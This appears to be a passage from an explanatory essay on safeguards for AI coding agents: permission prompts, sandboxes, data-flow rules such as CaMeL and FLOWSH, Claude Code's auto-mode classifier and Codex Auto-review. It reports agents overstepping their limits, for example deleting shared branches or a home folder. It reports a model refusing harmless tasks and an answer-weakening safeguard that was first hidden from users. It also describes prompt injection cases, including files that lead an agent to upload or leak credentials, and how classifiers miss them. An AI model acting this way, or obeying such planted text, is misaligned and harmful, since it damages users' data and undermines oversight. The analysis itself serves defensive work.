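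Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or concerning practices did so more often than others, so warning people about the risks may not help much.

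Repeated approval is also weak evidence of what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that it can reflect tiredness or a deadline instead of growing trust. A product that widens an agent's permissions after enough approvals could therefore be treating fatigue as consent. "Always allow" buttons carry a similar risk because, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out, they quietly extend what the agent may do.

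### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic tested permission prompts on 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Each worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through the session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

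The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a separate model judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to complete a two-by-two table of their decisions.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

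If either the testers or the automated check could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943, only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, compared with about 16 if the two had made errors independently, so the testers mostly noticed dangers that the check noticed too.

Testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate didn't change. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If the testers who reached 50 prompts had clicked faster than the others from the start, fatigue explains only part of the drop.

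The bigger limitation is that the testers worked on an artificial project and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. On the other hand, knowing that they were being evaluated could have made the testers more careful than usual. The study also measured only misses, not how often the automated check blocks harmless commands.

Anthropic ran the study on a product it was about to make the default. The gap is so large that bias in the design probably can't explain all of it, but the 13.6% comes from people clicking through a session, so it doesn't show what close reading can achieve. Earlier in the year, Anthropic said that auto mode was arguably a step back for anyone who carefully checks every action.

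### What the prompt shows

Better permission prompts can help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers decide whether to approve an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`, and several steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks fine on its own.

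Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests denied | Median decision time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

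Misses fell by 31 percentage points between the first and last prompts while wrongful denials rose by 6, so the extra information mostly made people better at telling the two kinds of request apart. The gain from reorganising the same facts is uncertain because the statistical range includes zero effect.

Even with the plainest prompt, the volunteers stopped 45% of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The tasks differ, but these volunteers also made only 12 decisions each, and half the requests were unsafe, whereas real coding sessions have far more prompts and hardly any attacks. The best prompt took about 17 seconds longer to answer than the plainest, which adds 28 minutes over 100 prompts. Few people would tolerate that, so informative prompts are practical only if something else removes most of the prompts.

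### Sandboxes

Some teams put limits in a rules file that the agent reads, but nothing makes the agent obey it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared such a file with a filter that blocks forbidden requests. In 90 steps behind the filter, agents tried to cross a limit in three steps without the file and two with it, and the filter blocked every attempt. The experiment was far too small to show whether the file helps, but one agent's score on hidden tests fell from 99% to 68% when it followed a rule in the file that clashed with the tasks.

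A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses an agent's commands can reach, however harmless the commands look. Anthropic introduced one for Claude Code in October 2025. It uses the operating system to stop commands from changing files outside the project folder, and it routes network traffic through a proxy, which forwards requests only to approved addresses. The same limits apply to any program that a command starts. Claude works within these limits without asking, and the user gets a prompt only when Claude tries to exceed them.

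The file and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, an agent that follows an attacker's instructions could send out the user's login keys. Without file limits, it could change the system to escape the sandbox and get network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

That figure measures interruptions, not harm. But the same reduction would cut a session's prompts from 100 to 16, well short of the 50 after which testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands. The remaining prompts also deserve more attention. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and every dangerous command needs to leave the sandbox, the share of prompts that are dangerous rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%.

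A sandbox overblocks whenever honest work needs something outside it. Anthropic calls its own sandbox safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new tool and anything that needs the network or the wider machine breaks the isolation. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, measured the loss with GPT-6.2 Sol, a current OpenAI model. They used 17 office-style tasks and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. They also hid malicious instructions in some of the office material and assumed the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the agent once it has read them. With nobody available to approve exceptions, the results were:

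| Sandbox | Office tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lax (allows everything) | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard (modelled on Claude Code's) | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict (read-only, package downloads only) | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |

The standard sandbox's failures came mainly from blocked network access. The strict one is secure mostly because the agent can hardly do anything.

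Isolation can also interfere with other security tools. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. Customers' monitoring software can't track what happens inside it, so administrators have to rely on exported logs, which Anthropic concedes are not the same as live monitoring.

### Harm inside the permitted area

Sandboxes underblock when an agent can do harm without leaving them. In the FLOWSH test, the three attacks that succeeded against the standard sandbox all wrote to a settings file of the user's code editor, and the sandbox allowed those writes.

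Cowork had a more serious failure. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The sandbox allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's servers, which Cowork needs to work. Anthropic had written in 2025 that sandboxing ensures that even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated", but that is only true if nothing reachable from inside the sandbox can receive stolen data.

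The company now treats every function at an approved address as something an attacker could use. It stopped the theft by making a proxy reject any request without the session's own credentials, which doesn't block Cowork's ordinary traffic. Theft can't always be stopped without blocking ordinary traffic. For example, if an agent may send email, hidden instructions can make it send private data in a plausible message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a similar warning about sandboxes in general.

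A sandbox can stop harm that a check on the user's intentions would miss. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code that included, among ordinary setup steps, instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, a model comparing actions with the user's wishes would have had no reason to flag them. A sandbox that blocked the address or kept the credentials out of Claude's reach would have prevented the leak, however the prompt was worded.

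This is a good argument for the position of Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, he says he trusts fixed limits on files and network connections much more than a model's judgement. But these limits work only if someone sets them correctly, and each exception for a new tool or website is another chance to make a mistake.

### CaMeL: rules about where data may go

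A sandbox either allows or blocks a network address, even if the address is acceptable for a public web search but not for a confidential file. Data-flow rules make the decision depend on the data being sent. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes CaMeL, the best-known system of this kind for agents.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

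1. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder to it.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so it can't act on anything it reads.
3. The software that runs the program labels the email as untrusted, because anyone could have written it. The address gets the same label because it came from the email.
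4. Before the reminder goes out, a rule checks the recipient. If the address is one the user already trusts, the program sends the message. Otherwise it can ask the user.

If the email contains hidden instructions to delete the user's files, no files are deleted, because the program has no step that deletes files and the model that wrote it never saw the email. An attacker could still get the quarantined model to return a false address, so CaMeL also needs the labels and the rule. These defences don't depend on recognising malicious wording, so rephrasing the attack doesn't help.

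Tallam and Miller say the original work reported that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a standard test of agents exposed to hidden instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compared CaMeL with undefended agents on another set of tasks. CaMeL's completion rate was 21.6 percentage points lower on average across five models, and 13.4 points lower for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers ran CaMeL without any data rules, so the whole loss came from having to write the program before seeing the data. They also had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, and an operator would have to do the same for each new tool.

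The data rules reduce task completion even more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with two models. Turning the rules on cut the share of runs completed from 67% with one model and 71% with the other to 37.5% with both. In another rerun, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. Developers of rival systems ran both tests, and CaMeL's results clearly depend on the model and the set-up, but in both tests full enforcement blocked a lot of legitimate work.

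Data-flow rules block some legitimate actions because their labels record where data came from, not whether it is dangerous. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the file is labeled untrusted, the rule forbids the payment.

Garby and colleagues built an agent called RANDORI, whose program can declare an exception before the agent reads any outside data, allowing a particular step to use a particular piece of untrusted data. With GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 75% of the banking runs. It enforces only some of CaMeL's rules, which may explain part of its lead over CaMeL.

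Across three models, attacks succeeded against RANDORI in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Forbidding exceptions would stop this attack, but with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, it lowered task completion from 75% to 62.5%. Garby and colleagues consider data-flow rules unable to catch such attacks, because detecting them requires judging the meaning of the text.

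### CaMeL's successors

CaMeL can also fail when several agents work together. One agent may put text from a web page into its instructions to another, which then treats the text as a trusted request. Multi-CaMeL, designed by Peters-Gill and colleagues, prevents this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with Multi-CaMeL.

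That average hides a difference that matters for the trade-off. Without any defence, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Fable 5 resisted 98.5%. On this test, then, CaMeL costs the strongest models completed tasks and prevents very little. The case for it rests on attackers who adapt to the model, because its protection doesn't depend on the model noticing them. (Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks without any attack present. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the test environment with attacks.)

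CaMeL checks each action when the program reaches it, so a long job can fail at the last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program against its rules before any tool runs. If it finds a violation, it shows the model where, so the model can repair the plan. It simplifies loops to keep this check manageable, and as a result it can reject some safe plans.

All of these systems are designed for tools with known effects, such as sending an email. A shell command can start any program, so nobody can reliably tell in advance what it will do. FLOWSH, which Kim and colleagues developed mostly at Microsoft, therefore runs the command in a sandbox and records which files the command opens and which addresses it contacts. FLOWSH holds back changes to files until the command has finished, and checks each network request before sending it. It allows actions that fit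 the rules and prompts the user about anything else.

Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with the lax sandbox, which they set to ask about every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe. FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office task (1.2 instead of 6.7) and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench (0.4 instead of 9.7). It completed 88.2% of the office tasks and 67.8% of Terminal-Bench, 8 and 10 percentage points less than the lax sandbox. Some of that loss is technical. For example, FLOWSH ends every process when a command finishes, so tasks that need a background server fail. Tasks also took 17% to 34% longer with FLOWSH.

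With nobody to approve exceptions, FLOWSH stopped all 40 attacks but completed only 58.8% of the office tasks. It succeeded in all 24 runs that didn't combine confidential and untrusted data, but in only 6 of the 27 that did. An agent that has read both a confidential design document and an untrusted web page can't search the web again without permission, because FLOWSH can't determine whether the search would reveal anything confidential. Tracking each piece of text would be more precise, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that labels can get lost when models paraphrase and combine what they read.

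FLOWSH can also let harmful actions through. The rules in the test let confidential data go anywhere as long as everything the agent has read is trusted, on the assumption that no attacker could then have influenced the agent. Whether those rules would have protected the tricked employee's credentials depends on whether the credentials file was labeled trusted.

The low number of prompts may be FLOWSH's most useful result. In 39 of 45 attacked runs, the first prompt was about the attack, so the user would not already have approved a string of harmless requests. But the simulated approver in these tests never made a mistake, whereas Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. FLOWSH can show the user which data would go where, the kind of information that helped the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study. Kim and colleagues haven't yet tested whether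 this information leads to better decisions.

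## Claude Code's auto mode: checking actions by the damage they can do

FLOWSH asks for few approvals, but a person still has to give each one. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, gives nearly all of them. Anthropic introduced this mode in March 2026 and began making it the default in August. The classifier checks only some actions, depending mainly on how much damage that kind of action can do and how easily someone could undo it.

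Before building auto mode, Anthropic kept an internal log of cases where agents overstepped. One agent deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a production database. In each case the agent was trying to help and took more initiative than the user wanted, with no attack involved. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, and it tuned auto mode's classifier mainly to catch this and honest mistakes.

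### Three routes for an action

Suppose a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. Claude first searches the project's files. This runs without a check because reading and searching change nothing. Claude then edits a script in the project folder, which also runs without a check because the user can restore the earlier version from version control. Finally, Claude tries to run a command that deletes every matching branch on the shared server. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder generally go to the classifier. It should block this command because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to reverse, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

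The first section's rule for when to block an action supports letting edits through. If undoing a bad edit is about as much trouble as wrongly blocking a good one, an edit is worth blocking only when it is more likely to be bad than good, and few edits are. A much smaller chance of a mistake justifies blocking a deletion that nobody can undo.

Auto mode also suspends the broad rules that many users had written to avoid permission prompts, such as letting any Python program run, because those rules would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Narrow rules stay in force. A rule that allows `npm test`, for example, lets Claude run whatever the project's tests contain, and Claude can edit those tests without a check. Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, which adds a short wait for each.

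The classifier is supposed to judge what an action would do, however the command is written. If Claude saves a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier evaluates the program. By November, Anthropic's documentation listed several dozen kinds of action that the classifier blocks by default, and most of them depend on whether the action can be undone or how far its effects spread. For example, Claude can cancel a job it started in the same session, but it can't irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session began. It can push code to the repository it is working in, but not to another organisation's repository unless the user has named that repository.

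Some of these rules have become looser. In March, Anthropic's examples of forbidden actions included pushing code directly to a project's main branch, but by November auto mode allowed this by default. As with Fable's rules on finding vulnerabilities, loosening a rule reduces blocks without making the classifier more accurate.

### What the classifier can't see

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations and the results of its tool calls from the classifier's input. An agent working to finish a task can produce persuasive reasons for a bad action, for example that the user implicitly approved it earlier, and a classifier that reads them may allow the action.

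The classifier doesn't receive tool results either, because they can contain text written by an attacker. If a file contains instructions for Claude to send login details to an outside address, the classifier never receives the file, but it can still detect that Claude is about to send login details and that the user never asked for this.

Anthropic also tested giving the classifier other inputs. When it added Claude's messages and the tool results, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. When the classifier saw only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

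A real judge can do better with less information because what it reads can mislead it. This is consistent with Ray's limit, under which extra information never raises the lowest achievable error, since the limit describes the best possible judge.

The restriction makes it hard for the classifier to check where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and Claude cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up the ID or guessed it. Anthropic accepts this in return for resistance to attacks. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts that Claude Code collects itself, so the agent can't add its own interpretation. For example, Claude Code checks whether a project has unsaved changes before running a command that would discard them, and whether the destination is public or private before a push.

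A separate scan reads the tool results before Claude sees them. If something looks like prompt injection, the scan adds a warning and passes the content on. This is much milder than blocking the content, so a false alarm does little harm. Hidden instructions can do harm only if the scan misses them or Claude follows them despite the warning, and they then lead to an action that the classifier accepts. The classifier never reads the tool results, so their wording can't fool it, and its errors should overlap less with the scan's than if both read the same text.

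### Which blocks a user can lift

A user can lift most blocks by asking for the specific action. For example, asking Claude to force-push a named branch authorises it to overwrite that branch's shared history, which a request to "clean up the repo" does not. The approval normally covers only that action. Users can also forbid actions in conversation, and a message such as "don't push" stays in effect until they withdraw it. But the classifier looks for that message again at each check, so the prohibition is lost if Claude Code shortens the transcript in a long session and drops the message.

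Anthropic has also added hard denials, which block an action even if the user asks for it. The built-in one covers sending code or secrets to an outside party. Anyone who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This overblocks users who have a good reason to share a file, but consent can be poor evidence that an upload is safe. The Anthropic employee who was tricked into pasting in a prompt that sent out their cloud credentials had, in effect, authorised the theft, but a hard denial would still apply in such a case.

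It would work only if the classifier recognised what was happening, because a hard denial still depends on a model's judgement. An operator who wants a fixed limit can write a deny rule, which Claude Code applies before the classifier checks the action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro do this for the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletion.

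### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. For example, under one default rule, the classifier blocks a forced deletion if the target is a variable whose value it can't determine. Claude can then try again with the actual path written out, which gives the classifier the information it lacked. If the deletion was harmless, the wrong block delayed it by a few seconds.

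After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts come back. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the next action.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, more than half of 200-action sessions would include at least one wrong block. If each one ended the session, auto mode would be nearly useless for long jobs. Because the session can continue after a block, most wrong blocks require only one retry.

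Random errors at this rate would hardly ever bring the prompts back. A session would need about 5,000 actions on average to collect twenty wrong blocks, and three in a row would be extremely rare. So when a session reaches either limit, the classifier is probably making a consistent error. According to Anthropic's documentation, the usual cause is that the classifier has no information about the company's systems. By default it trusts only the project folder and the servers already linked to the project, and it treats the team's own cloud storage as external. A company can describe its trusted systems in ordinary sentences, and Anthropic says that naming its code host and main internal services resolves the most common false positives. Claude Code ignores any such description inside the project, because a malicious project could otherwise declare an attacker's server trustworthy.

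Recovery can also increase misses, since an agent that has been stopped gets another attempt. If the classifier missed 17% of harmful attempts, independently each time, an agent that tried three times would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figure is probably lower, but the added risk is still a good reason to cap the number of blocks.

Anthropic has weakened that cap for runs with no user present. In March, such a run ended when it reached the limit. Now Claude continues, although the blocked action still doesn't run. This keeps a few mistaken blocks from ending a long job, but it also gives a misbehaving agent unlimited attempts.

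### What the second stage trades away

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is told to err on the side of blocking. The second reads the same material for each action the first one flagged, but reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out confidential data.

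| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Because this is a cascade, the second stage can only reduce false positives and increase misses. It still gives a better trade-off than raising the first stage's threshold would. If the first stage's scores followed the bell curves in the first section, raising its threshold until it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions would have raised misses to about 41%, compared with 17% for the two stages together. Careful reasoning evidently separates harmful actions from harmless ones better than a quick answer does.

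Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how much time a wrong block wastes. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over a million actions, the second stage then prevents about 81,000 wrong blocks and lets through 104 additional dangerous actions, or about one for every 780 wrong blocks prevented. If each wrong block wasted ten seconds, 780 would waste a little over two hours. Many people would give up two hours of an agent's time to save a production database, though most overeager actions do less damage than destroying one.

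Easy recovery therefore makes overblocking tolerable in auto mode, and under the cost rule it is also a reason to block more. The best reason to go beyond the first stage is that recovery sometimes fails. Some blocks have no safe way around them, and if 8.5% of actions were wrongly blocked, a session would reach twenty wrong blocks after about 235 actions. The permission prompts would then return, and so would the fatigue that auto mode was meant to relieve.

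In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger, such as a force push or a deletion, but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) as consent to overwrite the history. In March, Anthropic said it had tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but had found no fix that did more good than harm.

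### A stress test of ambiguous requests

An independent test focused on this weakness and got far worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Some named the exact target, and others were only hints, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For each request, the researchers listed what the agent was allowed to touch and placed those targets among others with nearly identical names that belonged to someone else or were still in use.

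Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in isolated test environments with simulated tools and attempted 253 actions that would change something. A language model compared each action with the list. A human checker agreed with its judgment on 44 of a sample of 50.

| | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 70.3% | 31.9% |
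| Anthropic's own test | 17% | 0.4% |

The gap exists mainly because the tests contain different actions. Nearly everything in ordinary coding sessions is plainly harmless, so a low false positive rate is much easier to achieve there. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions were bad enough for someone to refuse or flag them, while in the stress test, cancelling one wrong job in a development queue counts as a miss. Ji and colleagues say their figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's and don't predict error rates in everyday use.

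Another reason is that 93 of the actions were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode lets through. The simulated jobs and stored files existed only as entries in such files. When Claude couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often deleted it by editing its entry instead. This accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. Real cloud storage rarely works like that, so the simulation probably exaggerates this problem. But some real projects keep settings for live systems in ordinary files, and if another program acts on a bad edit straight away, restoring the old version may come too late.

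Even among the actions that the classifier did check, it blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones. Overall, its decisions were no better than chance, so changing the threshold would not have helped. This is probably because Anthropic removes the results of Claude's searches from what the classifier sees, and those results showed which job belonged to whom. Ji and colleagues similarly suggest that the classifier reacts to how sweeping a command looks rather than checking whether the user authorised the target, so a command that deletes one wrong branch looks routine.

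The pooled figure combines tasks with different results. When Claude was cancelling jobs, the gate blocked 47% of unauthorised actions and 10.5% of authorised ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent. The wrongful blocks came mostly from one task, restarting services, where the classifier often stopped restarts in production. Claude retried some of the blocked restarts, and each attempt counted separately. Anthropic also intended some of these blocks, because its rules don't treat a hint that a service "could use attention" as authorisation, while the researchers counted it as permission to restart the right service.

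Auto mode made little difference to the user in this test. Claude finished 32.8% of the tasks safely with it and 29.7% without any permission checks, a gain of four tasks out of 128. The test dates from April, before Anthropic gave the classifier more facts about the project and moved it to a newer model. The added facts cover unsaved work and the destination of a push, but not who owns a job on a shared cluster.

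### Tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to get harmful actions past auto mode in a two-week collaboration with Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and sent the successful ones to Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the coding project. Apollo then tested it again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

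The result on unseen attacks suggests a real improvement. But Anthropic gave no false positive rate for either version, so it isn't clear whether the classifier became better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones or just stricter. The extra information could have helped it recognize both kinds of action.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the question of when the classifier should step in, which affects both overblocking and underblocking. If Claude writes a risky line into a deployment script, the classifier could block it immediately, before any harm is possible, but it would then also block many drafts that nobody was going to run. It could instead wait until Claude runs or publishes the script, but then it has only one or two chances to catch the problem. Auto mode mostly waits, since it doesn't check ordinary edits.

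Anthropic also paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to measure prompt injection. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is very limited evidence about auto mode, because even with all permission checks off, only 0.09% of attempts, or about one in 1,100, succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so the result doesn't show how well attacks adapted to the newer models would work.

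Anthropic's evidence from real use has a different weakness because users chose their own mode. The company used a model to check sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users may choose manual approval for riskier work. One engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode whenever a session touches production systems and checks each action by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review were equally good.

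Gusto also found that roughly 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block, which Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, takes as evidence that the classifier is useful. False positives could equally explain that figure. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of 26-action sessions would include a block even if the agent never did anything wrong.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar check called Auto-review, which came out in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, and anything it can do there runs without review. When it needs to act outside it, for example to contact a website or change a file elsewhere, a second agent decides whether to allow it, instead of the user.

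*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. The other 720 needed review, and each would have prompted the user under manual approval. The second agent approved 713 of these and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

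With seven denials, at most 0.07% of all actions were wrongly blocked. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 test actions include the reads and edits that skip the classifier, so its 0.4% may not be comparable. In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions, but these were synthetic, while Anthropic's 17% comes from real ones. Auto-review missed 0.7% of prompt injections that tried to run malicious code or send out data, and 9.8% of all prompt injections, including those meant to delete or alter data. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the misses in this broader group weren't serious enough to deserve a block.

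The two companies made opposite choices about what the reviewer reads. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the product, explains that the reviewer sees tool results and the messages Codex writes to the user, but not Codex's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up, but seldom does. Such a reviewer could find out who owns job abc123, but it also reads whatever an attacker has planted in a file. In OpenAI's tests, people and automated attackers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. No published test has compared the two designs on the same ambiguous requests, where the difference should matter most.

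The Trajectory Labs test did include Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the check stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This benefit was much clearer than auto mode's, because attacks on the models tested with auto mode rarely succeeded even without it. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

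After a denial, Codex gets the reason and much the same instruction as Claude. It stops after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. The second limit covers only recent reviews, so occasional mistakes over a long job don't use it up, whereas they could use up auto mode's fixed limit of twenty denials. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

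OpenAI advises users who see too many routine requests for review to adjust the sandbox, for example by adding a folder that Codex often needs, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more. This reduces the number of reviews without making the reviewer less strict.

Neither check helps a user who has switched it off. In July, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted people's files. Sottiaux said this happened mostly when users had given Codex full access, without the sandbox or Auto-review. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the variable that points to the user's home folder, and mistakenly deleted the home folder itself. A sandbox limited to the project would have blocked that deletion without any need to judge the model's intentions.

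Auto mode on its own can both underblock and overblock during one attack. In August, Willison (2026) described a case where it allowed a command that started a malicious program. In a few runs, Claude noticed the program and tried to shut it down, but auto mode blocked the shutdown. Willison advises running unattended agents in a sandbox whenever an attack is possible. Claude Code can combine its sandbox with auto mode, so that the classifier reviews the network addresses a command requests and the sandbox blocks all others.

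## Visible and hidden blocks in Fable 5: seeing what still gets through

When Claude Code or Codex blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and can try something else. At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards weakened answers to requests about developing frontier language models (the most advanced ones) without telling the user. Anthropic apologised the next day and made these blocks visible.

### A safeguard without a notice

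Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which gave three examples of affected work: the software for a model's main training run, systems that spread training over many computers, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic could weaken an answer by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or making small trained adjustments to its weights. When Fable blocked a cybersecurity or biology request, the user got a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8, but these weakened answers still came from Fable and looked like any other.

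Anthropic says in the revised system card that it worries about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky models without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models. A spokesperson also cited national security, giving the example of foreign adversaries who might use Claude to optimise their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

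Flagged requests now go to an Opus model, and the user gets a notice. On the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software, the request fails by default. The response includes a reason with a category that a program can read, and the developer can then retry with another model.

Notifying users leaves the restriction itself in place, and some critics objected to that more than to the secrecy. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who complained that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do such research.

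### Why a hidden block can be narrower

Anthropic's defence of the original design, which Willison also quotes, was that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can target requests more narrowly, "with very few false positives".

A block notice shows an attacker which wording failed. The attacker can then reword the request until the notices stop, learning more about the boundary each time, so the operator needs a wide safety margin. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge from each answer whether the model withheld help.

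The first section's bell-curve example shows how much this could matter. Suppose visible notices help attackers lower the average harmful score from 3 to 2, while a hidden block leaves it at 3. To miss 15.9% of harmful requests in both cases, the operator needs a threshold of 1 for the visible block and 2 for the hidden one. At those thresholds, the visible block stops 15.9% of harmless requests, compared with 2.3% for the hidden one. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, but its statement gave no figure.

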